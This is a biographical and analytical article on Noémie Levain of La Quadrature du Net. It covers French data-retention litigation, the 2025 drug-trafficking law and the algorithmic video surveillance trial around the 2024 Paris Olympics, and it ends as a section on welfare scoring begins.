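# Noémie Levain, legal analyst at La Quadrature du Net

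## Her career and her role at La Quadrature du Net

Noémie Levain is a French lawyer who works on privacy and surveillance. She is a legal expert on the paid staff of La Quadrature du Net, an association that has campaigned and litigated against surveillance and censorship since 2008. Her public work goes back at least to 2021 and deals mostly with the powers French law gives police and intelligence services over people's data, and with the technology they use, including the AI video surveillance that France tested around the 2024 Paris Olympics.

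### The association and its paid team

Half a dozen activists started La Quadrature du Net as an informal collective. One of their first fights was against the Hadopi law, which created a French authority to pursue people who shared copyrighted files online. The collective became a declared association in 2013. La Quadrature du Net's *About us* describes it as between the free-software movement, with its hacker ethic, and the older human rights associations. It belongs to EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, and to the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique, a French coalition that includes Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and professional unions of magistrates and lawyers. Its fundraising appeal of late 2026 emphasized commercial tracking and the large platforms, which La Quadrature du Net accuses of helping states to censor.

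At La Quadrature du Net, "member" refers only to a group of about twenty people, mostly volunteers, who debate and set the strategy. A separate, paid "operational team" carries out their decisions and does the daily work of following legislation, running campaigns and holding workshops. La Quadrature du Net's *2025 Activity Report* (2026) counted 18 members and nine employees at the end of 2025. (The team page gives 21 members, as it did in 2024.) Under the association's financial rules, the *Règlement financier* (2025), the members delegate to each member the power to make and supervise spending commitments.

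Levain is on the association's paid staff, so an article, petition or court filing in its name represents a collective position. Outsiders can identify her contribution only where she signed or spoke.

In July 2026 the team page listed eight people, only two of them legal experts, Levain and Bastien Le Querrec. The association's budget limits how many people it can employ. It has around €500,000 a year, more than half of it from individual donations and most of the rest from foundations. In 2025 it lost a long-standing funder, the Open Society Foundations, and closed the year with a deficit of nearly €50,000. It had employed eleven people a year earlier.

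### The institutions it works through

In May 2024, La Quadrature du Net went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, after the government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. It first asked for an emergency order, which the court refused for lack of urgency. It then filed an appeal for abuse of power, the ordinary French procedure for annulling unlawful administrative decisions. The court annulled the block in April 2025. The association called the result only half a victory because, in its reading, the judges had accepted the principle of "extra-legal censorship".

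A different body, the Conseil constitutionnel, decides whether French statutes comply with the constitution. Only the president, the prime minister, the heads of the two chambers and groups of at least sixty deputies or senators can refer a newly passed law to it. An association can instead send in written observations, or intervene when someone in an existing lawsuit raises a constitutional question. La Quadrature du Net intervened in this way in January 2022, in a case about telephone and internet records.

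The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in Luxembourg, interprets EU law for national courts. A French association normally reaches it only if a French judge agrees to refer a question, which can take years. In its case against the Hadopi authority, La Quadrature du Net asked for a referral in August 2019, and the Conseil d'État referred the question in June 2021. The CJEU held two hearings and ruled largely against the association in April 2024. The case then returned to the Conseil d'État, where it was still pending at the end of 2025.

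In 2023, La Quadrature du Net and several European partners contested the EU regulation on terrorist content online by challenging the French decree that applied it. Only the CJEU can declare an EU regulation invalid, so they needed the Conseil d'État to refer the question to it. The Conseil d'État declined, and the case ended there in 2025. La Quadrature du Net's annual report, *Bilan d’activités 2023*, had already criticised the Conseil d'État for a lack of independence and presented European litigation as a way around that court.

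The CNIL, France's data protection authority, takes complaints, carries out inspections and imposes fines. Its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) records a faster rise in complaints and a stable number of fines, some of them large. The authority also reminded municipalities of the rules on excessive video surveillance. La Quadrature du Net both files complaints with the CNIL and criticises it. The association's complaint against the interior ministry in September 2022 had more than 15,000 signatures, the most of any it has filed.

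### Lawsuits, parliament and campaigns

La Quadrature du Net usually combines lawsuits with other work, as it did in a dispute over exam software described in its *Bilan d’activités 2022* (2023). Students at the distance-learning institute of the University of Paris 8 objected to TestWe, a program that watched candidates during remote exams. The association analysed the program, published its criticism and intervened in court on the students' side. In December 2022 the administrative court in Montreuil found serious doubt about whether the tool was proportionate and suspended its use until a full hearing. The next month the association answered a CNIL consultation on the same practice. The university ended its contract with the company, which gave the students what they wanted, but the court then had nothing left to decide and never clarified the law on remote exam monitoring.

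By its own account, La Quadrature du Net has a weaker record in parliament. In 2023 it gave evidence to special committees of both chambers on the SREN bill to regulate the internet. It also worked on interoperability amendments, which would let people on one social network communicate with people on another. The Green, left-wing and centrist groups in the National Assembly took up the amendments, but the Assembly did not adopt them. La Quadrature du Net had already told a funder in 2021 that the effect of its advocacy was "assez limitée" (fairly limited), and it has responded by combining that work with public campaigns that bring outside pressure. These campaigns do not always work. Its 2025 campaign against a drug trafficking law, which widened surveillance powers well beyond that subject, drew press attention to the bill, but parliament still passed most of the provisions it opposed.

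The association is similarly frank about litigation, describing its results as uneven and saying that the cases are useful partly because they force a subject into public debate. This is a reasonable defence of a lost case, but also a convenient one, since it would apply to almost any lawsuit that gets press coverage. The TikTok and TestWe cases are better evidence that litigation is useful, because a court annulled or suspended a specific decision in each.

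This is the setting for what Levain's biographies call "strategic litigation", which means choosing cases for their effect on the law or public policy, beyond the interests of the people directly involved.

### Titles and dates

The earliest dated description of her work, from 14 May 2021, is in the biographical note accompanying *CJEU rulings v. French intelligence legislation* (Messaud and Levain, 2021). This English-language article criticised the Conseil d'État's treatment of EU law on data retention. The note describes her as a lawyer at the Paris bar who dealt with privacy and technology. It also calls her a member of La Quadrature du Net, where she worked on strategic litigation and helped to promote actions against surveillance. "Member" may mean formal membership or simply that she was part of the organisation. The note does not mention a salaried post.

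On 21 February 2022, Levain took part in a public debate on digital technology and security, which the French think tank Renaissance Numérique organised with the weekly magazine *L'Express* before the presidential election. Renaissance Numérique's published summary, *Numérique au service de la sécurité* (2022), introduces her as "chargée d'analyse politique et juridique" (roughly, policy and legal analyst) at La Quadrature du Net. It also calls her "la juriste", while it describes another speaker, Alexandre Archambault, as an "avocat" at the Paris bar.

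La Quadrature du Net listed her on its team page as a legal expert on its paid team in May 2024, and still did so in July 2026. Each of these descriptions connects her name with the association, so they are unlikely to concern two different people.

| Date | Description | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Privacy and technology lawyer at the Paris bar; member of the association | Note to the article by Messaud and Levain |
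| February 2022 | "Chargée d'analyse politique et juridique" | Renaissance Numérique's summary of the debate |
| May 2024 | Legal expert, paid team | Association's team page |
| July 2026 | Legal expert, paid team | Association's team page |

None of these sources names the university where she studied, or gives the date on which she joined the bar or the staff.

The change from "lawyer at the Paris bar" to "juriste" matters more in French than in English. A *juriste* is anyone who works as a legal specialist, for instance in a company, ministry or association, and doesn't need to belong to a professional body. An *avocat* has joined a bar and sworn an oath, is subject to the bar's disciplinary rules, and may represent clients in court. French rules generally prevent a practising *avocat* from taking an ordinary salaried job outside a law firm, which is a good reason not to apply her 2021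 title to her present post. Her later titles don't show whether she is still registered with the bar, but she would keep her training as a lawyer even if she had left.

A *juriste* can still do a good deal of litigation. An appeal for abuse of power before the Conseil d'État, like the one over TikTok, does not require an *avocat*, so an association's own staff can write it.

Translation adds to the confusion. English "lawyer" covers both French words, while "attorney" normally implies a right to represent clients and so fits only *avocat*. "Jurist" suggests a judge or a legal scholar to many English readers, though it looks like the natural equivalent of *juriste*. A journalist who calls Levain an activist is also accurate, but is describing what her employer does. "Legal expert", the association's own English term, avoids most of these problems.

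### Press and public appearances

Levain's 2021 article was for an international readership interested in intelligence law. Her debate with *L'Express*, which included a practising *avocat* and a magistrate of the Paris court of appeal, was for a general French public. Journalists have also interviewed her about video surveillance at the Olympics.

Levain is one of several people who speak for the association. A National Assembly committee of inquiry into France's digital dependencies heard civil society groups in its 2025–26 session, and the official record (*Compte rendu*) lists Le Querrec as the association's representative, with the title *juriste*. The association's 2023 collection of broadcast interviews includes appearances on Radio France, France Culture, France Info, a regional France 3 station and the online channel Blast, but it rarely identifies the speaker.

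The association's press counts have the same limitation, since they sort coverage by subject, but they give an idea of the demand for its spokespeople. It recorded 273 interviews and mentions in 2021 and 183 in 2022, and attributed the fall partly to different news and partly to its own less careful monitoring. The categories in its 2025 list add up to 224 articles. The largest group, with 58, was surveillance and algorithmic video surveillance, and another 31 articles covered the TikTok case. Ten were about its campaign on algorithms in the welfare system, the subject of a lawsuit it filed with fourteen other organisations in October 2024.

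## Data retention and police powers before the courts

French law has long required telephone and internet companies to keep a year of records about all their customers. These records, called connection data or metadata, show who contacted whom, when and from where, and which IP address (the number that identifies a connection online) each person used. They don't include what people say or write. Levain set out her objections to this system in the May 2021 article she wrote with her La Quadrature du Net colleague Arthur Messaud for about:intel, a website on surveillance and intelligence law.

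### The two rulings on data retention

La Quadrature du Net and others, including the non-profit internet provider French Data Network, challenged the French rules at the Conseil d'État. In July 2018 the Conseil d'État suspended French Data Network's case until the CJEU ruled on the EU law involved. The CJEU gave its ruling on 6 October 2020.

The CJEU had already held twice that a state may not order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. It kept that rule but allowed governments to impose general retention while they face a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The instruction to operators must have a time limit and be open to effective review, and the practice must not become systematic. The court also allowed operators to store everyone's IP addresses to help fight serious crime. It accepted a "quick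 freeze" as well, in which an authority orders operators to preserve, for a limited time, data relevant to a serious offence or a security threat.

The Conseil d'État applied this judgment on 21 April 2021, in decision no. 393099. The government had asked it to disregard the CJEU's case law altogether, but the court refused. In a passage translated by Verfassungsblog (2021), the judges said that a French administrative court could not deprive CJEU decisions of their binding force, even on the ground that the CJEU had exceeded its powers.

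The Conseil d'État checked that EU law left room for two requirements of the French constitution, preventing breaches of public order and finding offenders. According to *Connection data*, the court's English summary of the ruling, the existing threat to national security justified general data retention for the time being. The constitutional requirements were protected as long as investigators could consult the data in serious cases. The court ordered the government to reassess the threat regularly and to require the intelligence services to get an independent authority's clearance to use the data.

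This kept most of the old system. Operators store everyone's data because of the security threat, and investigators of serious crime then "freeze" and use part of that data. One practical argument for the arrangement is that a freeze order can preserve only records that still exist, and nobody knows before a crime whose records the police will need.

### The charge of deliberate misreading

Messaud and Levain argued that the Conseil d'État had rescued a law that plainly failed the CJEU's test. The French retention provisions covered criminal offences in general, attacks on computer systems and even the illegal sharing of copyrighted files, but did not mention national security. To fit them into the national security exception, the judges read into them the aim of defending the nation's "fundamental interests". The judges then described a threat going back to 2015 that included terrorism,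 foreign interference, industrial espionage and radical political groups. Messaud and Levain objected that such a broad list would make the threat perpetual.

The about:intel article's argument about time limits was well founded. The CJEU required a temporary instruction, but the French duty to retain data came from permanent legislation that applied to every operator. The Conseil d'État treated that legislation as if it were an instruction and objected only to the lack of periodic review. The article predicted a yearly clause that the government would keep renewing. The prime minister did sign a one-year retention order in October 2021, and another in October 2022.

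On IP addresses, they objected that a judge would assess the seriousness of an offence too late. Under the ruling, the judge would decide this case by case when investigators wanted to consult the data, after operators had already stored the whole population's addresses.

They also rejected the use of data retained for national security in criminal cases, because it lets the national security exception undo the ban on general data retention for fighting crime. The CJEU took the same view in April 2022 in the Irish case *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, ruling that police fighting serious crime may not use traffic and location data that operators keep for everyone on national security grounds.

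Their complaint that the Conseil d'État should not have assessed the threat is weaker. They said French law leaves this judgement to parliament, as with a state of emergency. But the CJEU had required effective review, and a court can hardly provide that without asking whether the threat exists.

The rest of the article deals with the intelligence services. French law let them consult connection data for any of fifteen "fundamental interests", including the country's major economic interests and its foreign policy. The services could also track a phone's location in real time for the same purposes, although the CJEU had limited real-time collection to people with a link to terrorism. According to Messaud and Levain, the Conseil d'État refused to discuss either point.

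The judges found the oversight of intelligence surveillance inadequate and required a change within six months. The CNCTR, the commission that reviews this surveillance, could only advise. If the government ignored its advice, the commission could go to the Conseil d'État, which had no deadline for ruling. The judges accepted the emergency procedure, however, under which surveillance can begin before any review. The two lawyers feared that the reform would simply extend the emergency model, with a faster ruling but still no binding decision before the surveillance started.

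Other critics agreed with much of this. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, also concluded that the French ruling distorted the CJEU's position. A second commentary in Verfassungsblog (2021) criticised a definition of security so loose that France could invoke it against virtually any EU legislation. The accusation of deliberate misinterpretation in the article's subtitle rests on how far the ruling departs from the CJEU's conditions. That departure does not necessarily show dishonesty, since the judges may equally have been willing to stretch the text to avoid an open conflict with the CJEU.

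La Quadrature du Net has since partly won the Hadopi case over IP addresses. On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État annulled part of the government's refusal to repeal the decree on data processing for copyright enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of State issued ruling in lawsuit partially annulling refusal to repeal*.

### The 2022 debate on safeguards

In the debate of 21 February 2022, Levain argued more broadly that surveillance powers grow because governments use fear during crises to make exceptional laws and technologies permanent. Her main example was Covid-19, when she believed the state first responded with repression and presented technology as the solution to the pandemic. She said that France had normalised methods of control that its government had criticised in China in 2020. She also blamed the companies that sell surveillance tools, saying that they profit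 from a sense of insecurity and so have a reason to spread or even create it.

Levain also said that government representatives regularly failed to explain to the Conseil d'État or the CJEU why they needed a particular technology. Renaissance Numérique's summary gives no example of such a hearing and doesn't name any company that had stirred up fear, so these claims are hard to test.

Myriam Quéméner, the magistrate on the panel, thought the safeguards still worked: "Tout est encadré, et tout peut être contesté devant un juge" (everything is regulated, and everything can be challenged before a judge). Investigators may capture data from devices only in particularly serious cases, such as terrorism and organised crime. She considered private companies less restricted than the state. They can locate someone who wants to buy a sofa, she said, while criminal law narrowly limits geolocation.

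Levain answered that the safeguards often failed in practice. The Conseil constitutionnel had just allowed police to film from drones for public order purposes, and she said there had been no debate about the danger inherent in the technology. She also cited the TAJ, a national police file that includes people who were never charged or were acquitted. She said police were running facial recognition searches on it without the prior check by a magistrate that the law required.

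Later events in Marseille lend support to both women. The drone ruling had allowed police to use drones only where less intrusive means would not do. In December 2024 a judge suspended drone surveillance of the Canet immigration detention centre for lack of proof that this condition was met. According to Levain's *Contribution extérieure sur la loi* (2025), the prefect then issued 20 more orders and published them the day before the surveillance began or only hours before. A judge has 48 hours to rule on an urgent application and often takes longer, so people could still go to court, as Quéméner had said, but not in time to stop the drones.

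Alexandre Archambault, the practising *avocat*, agreed with Levain that exceptional tools had become ordinary and that the arguments for them were unconvincing. He blamed rushed parliamentary procedures and laws passed after attacks or health crises without any review of existing powers. Quéméner agreed about the lack of review and cited new legislation on phishing, which the law already punished as fraud. But Archambault accepted that collecting data could help the state against serious crime, and wanted strict rules settled in advance. Levain doubted that digital repression had produced security, and wanted the debate to turn to mutual aid, community associations and care.

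Levain proposed that the CNIL should force a public debate on each new security technology before its introduction. She said that France had created the authority to control the state's files on its citizens, but that it no longer had binding power. The claim about binding power is not literally true, since in October 2024 the CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries over the TAJ, which contains many errors, and ordered them to comply with the law. Her description is much more accurate for new legislation, on which the CNIL only gives an opinion. In 2021 it said that a surveillance bill had to explain how the state would copy and analyse internet traffic, but the law, as Levain later pointed out, still contained no such explanation.

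The published summary names the wrong court when it reports Levain's criticism of the Conseil d'État for inverting a decision on data retention. It attributes the October 2020 decision to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU institution, instead of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The error may be the editor's, because it appears in a paraphrase rather than a quotation, and her 2021 article names the right court throughout.

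Four days after the debate, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down the old rules on general retention for criminal investigations. In its commentary, it acknowledged the influence of the CJEU's case law. The decision had limited practical effect because Parliament had already replaced those rules.

### The 2025 drug-trafficking law

On 27 May 2025, Levain signed a 26-page submission to the Conseil constitutionnel on behalf of La Quadrature du Net in case 2025-885 DC. The association had already sent deputies an unsigned analysis, *Note sur la proposition de loi* (2025), which argued that the bill's surveillance measures undermined criminal procedure and the separation of powers. The Ministère de la Justice defended the new powers in *Première présentation des dispositions pénales issues de la loi n° 2025-532* (2025) as a response to criminals' mobility and heavy use of digital tools.

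On 12 June 2025, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down all or part of six of the 38 articles before it. The submission had challenged nine measures.

| Measure attacked | Result |
|---|---|
| Article 1: freer exchange of information between intelligence services | Stayed in the law |
| Article 13: more information from prosecutors to intelligence services | Stayed in the law |
| Article 15: algorithms that scan network traffic for signs of organised crime | Conseil struck down the whole article |
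| Article 28: police orders to remove online offers of drugs | Conseil upheld it for manifestly illegal content |
| Article 29: identity records for users of prepaid communications | Stayed in the law |
| Articles 38 and 39: remote activation of microphones and cameras | Conseil upheld them for sufficiently serious and complex offences |
| Article 40: surveillance details in a file closed to the defence | Conseil banned convictions based on this evidence but kept the file |
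| Article 54: background checks for more jobs | Stayed in the law |
| Article 56: prison drones | Conseil struck down a different part, on video hearings |

Some measures that stayed in the law may not have been among the 38 articles before the Conseil, so the Conseil did not necessarily approve them. The association also cannot take sole credit for the successes. Members of parliament brought the case, and two of them, Amirshahi and Regol (2025), said the decision partly granted their own requests.

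The clearest success concerned article 15, which dealt with what the French call "black boxes". Intelligence services use these devices to run algorithms over a whole network's traffic and find suspicious patterns, then use other methods to target the people flagged. Levain compared this to a huge fishing net. She argued that the Conseil had accepted the technique in 2015 only because it was meant to prevent terrorism and excluded the content of communications. Parliament had since extended it to foreign interference and to full web addresses, which can reveal what someone is reading, since the address of a news article often contains its headline. There were five black boxes by 2023, but no public information about whether they were useful. The Conseil struck down article 15 because the law did not sufficiently limit the data that the algorithms could target. That reasoning is close to her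 point about web addresses, but much narrower than her claim that scanning a whole network is mass surveillance by nature.

Article 40 let investigators withhold details such as the date, time and place of a device's installation where disclosure would seriously endanger someone's life or safety. When the government asked the Conseil d'État for advice in March 2025, it said it wanted to protect the people who install and remove the devices. Levain replied that investigations are already secret in their early stages, and that suspects cannot contest surveillance if they do not know it happened. The CNCDH, the official human rights commission, expressed a similar concern about the rights of the defence in its *Déclaration sur la proposition de loi* (2025).

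Although this evidence can no longer justify a conviction, the Ministère de la Justice confirmed that investigators may still use it as a lead. Levain had warned that hidden surveillance can lead police to other evidence, which can then convict someone who never learns how police found it. The Syndicat des avocats de France criticised the decision as the bare minimum in the title of its press release, *Le service minimum du Conseil constitutionnel sur la loi narcotrafic* (2025).

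Against remote activation, Levain cited a November 2023 decision in which the Conseil had struck down an earlier version of the power, partly because it would record bystanders and the inside of people's homes. She argued that the new version covered any connected object with a microphone or camera, including baby monitors and cars, and depended on spyware. The precedent was not enough to defeat the new version. She had more success with article 28, against which she had cited a 2020 decision rejecting a power to remove content whose illegality depended on the administration's judgement alone. The Conseil left the article in place but required the illegality to be manifest.

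She objected to article 29 partly because of its drafting. Senators had wanted buyers of prepaid SIM cards to identify themselves, but the final wording could also cover a paid messaging app. She opposed article 13 because it would involve secret services in the search for offenders, which is the job of the judicial authorities. Article 54, in her view, could lead to activists losing a job, since background checks draw on files that record political opinions. On prison drones, she complained that the law did not require the authorities to publish their decisions, so nobody could challenge them in time.

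The submission overstated what article 1 would do. According to Levain, the article abolished the prime minister's prior authorisation both when a service passed on information for a new purpose and when the information came from a technique the recipient could not have used itself. *Loi no 2025-532 du 13 juin 2025*, published in the Journal officiel (2025), removes the authorisation only for a change of purpose and keeps it for such techniques. Changes of purpose can still be unjustified, as the submission showed with a case from the CNCTR's 2021 report. A service had obtained information collected for foreign policy reasons by claiming to need it to prevent collective violence, but the commission found that none of the information concerned collective violence.

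## AI video surveillance and the Paris Olympics

In May 2023 France became the first EU country to legalise AI analysis of live video from public places. The government presented this as a temporary trial for large events, above all the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games of 2024. Levain criticised it in at least four international media outlets.

### How the software works

Algorithmic video surveillance, or VSA in French, usually runs on existing cameras. The software searches live images for events that its programmers have defined as possible threats to public safety, according to the CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024).

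A company first trains the software on many images. Staff then calibrate each camera by marking the area to watch and setting thresholds. In the French trial, for example, operators might set the crowd alert to trigger when more than ten people are standing at a density above five per square metre. A suitcase could trigger an alert after a minute unattended. When the software detects an event, it shows an operator the type of event, and the operator checks the picture and decides whether to act.

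The software's accuracy depends a lot on where the camera is. The official evaluation of the trial, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), gives the example of a passenger on a station platform whose head and chest can overlap the track in a flat image, causing a false intrusion alert. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic water sports venue, insects and branches moving in the wind also caused false alerts.

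### The Technopolice campaign and the 2023 law

La Quadrature du Net began its Technopolice campaign against new police technology in French towns in 2019, four years before the Olympics law. The group's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) listed several systems that towns were already using or developing. Marseille was working with the company SNEF to detect "abnormal" behaviour. Suresnes had let another company, XXII, train its algorithms on the town's population, and Roubaix had installed Briefcam, which can follow an individual.

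The legality of these systems was doubtful. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023, which was Article 7 of the bill, created a legal basis for one kind of use. Five associations objected to it before the Conseil constitutionnel in a joint submission, OLN (2023), but the article stayed in the law.

The law allowed the software at sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The bill would have ended the trial at the end of 2024, but the final law let it run until 31 March 2025. The news site Context lists eight things the software could look for: movement against the flow, people in prohibited zones, crowd movements, overcrowding, abandoned packages, weapons, a person on the ground and fire.

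According to the CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, the law banned facial recognition and biometric identification. It also required human supervision at all times. People could ask to see images of themselves but could not object to the analysis, because the decree applying the law had removed that right.

### Her statements to the press

Levain spoke to the news agency AFP while the National Assembly was debating the bill. AFP's *French MPs fight over AI-assisted Olympics surveillance* (24 March 2023) spells her first name "Naomi". She said governments typically used the Olympics to pass measures that would fail in normal times. She called the bill a "favour to industry" because many of the leading companies were French. She said the Games would be "a shop window and a laboratory for security", where companies could test their products and collect training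 data.

She also told AFP that smart cameras would have made no difference at the Stade de France in 2022, when Liverpool supporters were crushed together outside the Champions League final. She blamed bad crowd management. Placing barriers and directing the flow of people takes human expertise, she said, and "no camera can do that".

Hugh Schofield of the BBC also interviewed her, as did WIRED in July 2024. On 31 July, during the Games, The Nation published Boykoff and Zirin's *The Olympics Have Turned Paris Into a Panopticon* (2024), which calls her an attorney. She told them that the Olympics were a convenient pretext for introducing the technology quickly, and that police would use it to increase "social control". She said it could discriminate "technologically and politically", letting security forces single out activists, migrants and homeless people. She also called it hypocritical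 to sell the technology to the public as an Olympic measure when its use had started before the Games and would continue long after them.

Representatives of La Quadrature du Net had already made these arguments when they met members of the Comité d'évaluation on 3 June 2024, complaining of a pretext and of hypocrisy.

Her argument about industry, which she had also made in the 2022 debate, is partly right. Two French companies supplied the software: Wintics for most of the trial and Videtics for Cannes. Operators reported the software's failures, and the companies used these reports to improve its training, although it did not learn by itself during the trial. "Laboratory" is therefore a fair description. But the fact that the companies benefited does not show that the government passed the law to help them.

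The evidence on discrimination is mixed. The software sometimes flagged people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects, which supports what Levain said about technical discrimination. Boykoff and Zirin added that such software could target people dressed in black, but the algorithms in the French trial used no identifying details, not even the colour of clothes.

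The Comité d'évaluation also found no use of the software outside the permitted events, sites and purposes. When someone seemed to have sabotaged optical cables at Versailles, the Paris police did not use the software to look for the culprit because they were unsure the law allowed it. Officers watched the footage themselves and found that a stone marten had done the damage. The risk of political use depends more on what later laws allow than on what happened in 2024.

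Levain also told Boykoff and Zirin that the authorities had searched the digital histories of nearly a million prospective Olympic workers during background checks, and that many had been denied jobs because of protests or other perceived resistance to the state. The article gives no figure for these refusals.

### Whether the software processes biometric data

The association's main legal argument was that software that analyses bodies and movements processes biometric data even without facial recognition. EU data protection law defines biometric data as personal data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm their unique identification. The law forbids processing such data in principle, with exceptions for reasons such as an important public interest.

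It was fairly clear that the cameras handled personal data, because the CNIL had concluded in July 2022 that analysing images of people counts as processing personal data even if the system deletes or anonymises the images very quickly. It was less clear whether the data were also biometric.

In January 2023 the association sent members of parliament a dossier, La Quadrature du Net (2023), arguing that the Olympic systems would process biometric data. It went through the conditions in the legal definition of such data, including the requirement that the processing aim at unique identification, and relied on a broad definition that France's rights ombudsman had published in 2022. If the data were biometric, the government would have to prove that the processing was proportionate and absolutely necessary, which the association said was impossible for the Games. The association also opposed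 legalising one use at a time and called for a ban.

An interior ministry spokesman denied this to AFP, saying the planned processing involved neither biometric data nor facial recognition. The Conseil d'État had taken the same view in its advice on the bill.

The Comité d'évaluation largely agreed with the ministry. The association had told the committee that a person's silhouette could count as biometric data, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme had raised the same concern about a person's walk. The committee replied that the permitted uses excluded collecting data on how people walk. It acknowledged a dispute over whether operators may use an alert about a silhouette to find the same person on other cameras, but accepted the practice for the time being.

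The ministry has the better argument about the system used at the Games, because that system could not tell one person from another. For example, it could miss a bag abandoned by a traveller if a stranger then stood beside it. The association's argument is much stronger for a tool like Briefcam, which can follow a chosen person. The association also has a point about the Olympic system, because an operator can identify someone the software has flagged without identifying.

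### The government's case and the results of the trial

The government said it needed the software to manage crowds of millions and to spot dangers. Human operators cannot watch every screen; the national railway, the SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to monitor them. The sports minister, Amélie Oudéa-Castéra, told deputies that the trial had a precise time limit and that human judgement "remains decisive". Laanstra-Corn and Sewell (2024) reported in *Algorithmic Surveillance Takes the Stage at the Paris Olympics* that officials also argued that exceptional situations required exceptional means.

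The public mostly agreed with the government. In a survey of 1,005 people for the Comité d'évaluation, 81% supported AI cameras that detect risky situations without recognising individuals. But 62% thought AI would make general surveillance commonplace, and only one in five said they knew exactly what the trial involved. When asked about priorities for public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% chose AI video.

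Wintics did not offer weapon detection because it considered it too unreliable. It also said that the ministry had known from the start that the software had difficulty detecting falls.

About 200 cameras in the Paris region used AI for the Olympics, according to Le Monde figures in TechRadar's *The 2024 Paris Olympics are gone*, and the system also covered 46 metro stations. Results varied greatly by type of event. The table gives figures from the SNCF, the Paris police and the RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

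| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a prohibited zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
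| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |

Before the Games, the Paris police dropped the detection of people on the ground because the software confused them with objects of a similar size. The police produced no statistics for the Olympics. Operators rarely checked how many events the software had missed, so the available figures cover only how often its alerts were wrong.

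Correct alerts were often useless. Of the SNCF's 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects, 81 concerned cleaning equipment. The RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics and passed 14 of them to its command post. At the Cannes film festival, the software produced 37,194 alarms, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. Results in Cannes improved later in the year, and at the Christmas market municipal police investigated a weapon after an alert and found a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

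The Comité d'évaluation found that the software led to one intervention by the Paris police during the Games and four by the SNCF. It called the operational value "limited but real". The RATP, for instance, had halved its response time after an alert. The committee also noted that the exceptional number of police and staff at the venues left little for the software to add. The Games were therefore a poor test of how useful it would be on an ordinary day, though the government had given them as the reason for introducing it.

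The trial did not directly test what Levain said about the Stade de France. The SNCF did not use the software in the stations near the stadium during the Olympics because it had enough staff there. Crowd-density alerts were among the more reliable, so a well-placed camera might have given a warning in 2022. But Levain's argument was about crowd management, and an alert can't move a barrier or open another route.

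### From a trial for the Games to 2030

Levain was right that the trial would outlast the Games. Her colleague Félix Tréguer had told TechRadar much the same, calling the experiments a first step towards legalisation.

The evaluators left the decision on the trial's future to politicians. A Senate fact-finding mission then concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The Senate's summary gives several reasons for continuing, including that the police, the transport operators and Cannes were all interested.

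Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. Pauget's *Amendement No 211 (Rect)* proposed moving the end date from 31 March 2025 to 31 December 2027. On 24 April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension because it had no link, even indirect, to the original bill. The ruling was about parliamentary procedure and did not settle whether the technology was acceptable. La Quadrature du Net cited it a month later in the submission Levain signed on the drug-trafficking law.

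The trial had expired by then and stayed expired for nearly a year, until the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps revived it. The new end date is 31 December 2027, about two years before those Games. One supporter had acknowledged in the Assemblée nationale's law committee that the extension would end before the Games. The supporter argued that preparations for 2024 had been too rushed to show what the technology could do, but that an experiment should not go on forever.

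Four months later Parliament extended the trial again, until 2030, through the RIPOST law on public order. RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026) reports the law's final adoption on 21 July 2026. The government had justified the extension in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026), saying that the purpose was still to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, and that more varied and frequent use would produce better evidence.

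The amendment added buildings and public places at particular risk, such as tourist sites, which the interior minister would list. It also covered events outside sport and culture, such as an international summit. Because summits regularly attract protests, this makes Levain's concern about activists more relevant than it was during the Games. A separate amendment in the Assemblée nationale sought to prevent the software's use at political and trade union demonstrations.

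The Conseil constitutionnel upheld almost all of the RIPOST law during the summer, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). Under Article 50 of the final text, authorisations can last up to three months, and the authorities can renew them for as long as the threat continues. The association expects this to allow almost permanent surveillance in some places. The scheme is still formally an experiment, but it no longer depends on a particular event.

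The government's amendment kept the ban on facial recognition, so this law has not brought the move to more intrusive technology that the association fears. The deputy Paul Midy also proposed legalising similar software in supermarkets, but the joint committee of the two chambers removed his amendment from the bill. La Quadrature du Net says shops continue to install such software although both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found it illegal.

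In September 2026, the list of buildings was still unknown. It was also unclear which companies would supply the software and whether the committee that evaluated the first trial would also evaluate the new one.

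## Welfare scoring and the EU AI Act

La Quadrature du Net also campaigns against surveillance in the welfare system. Since 2010 the CNAF, the national family benefits fund, has used an algorithm to help its local offices, the CAF, choose which recipients to check. The algorithm produces what the CNAF calls a risk score and the association calls a suspicion score.

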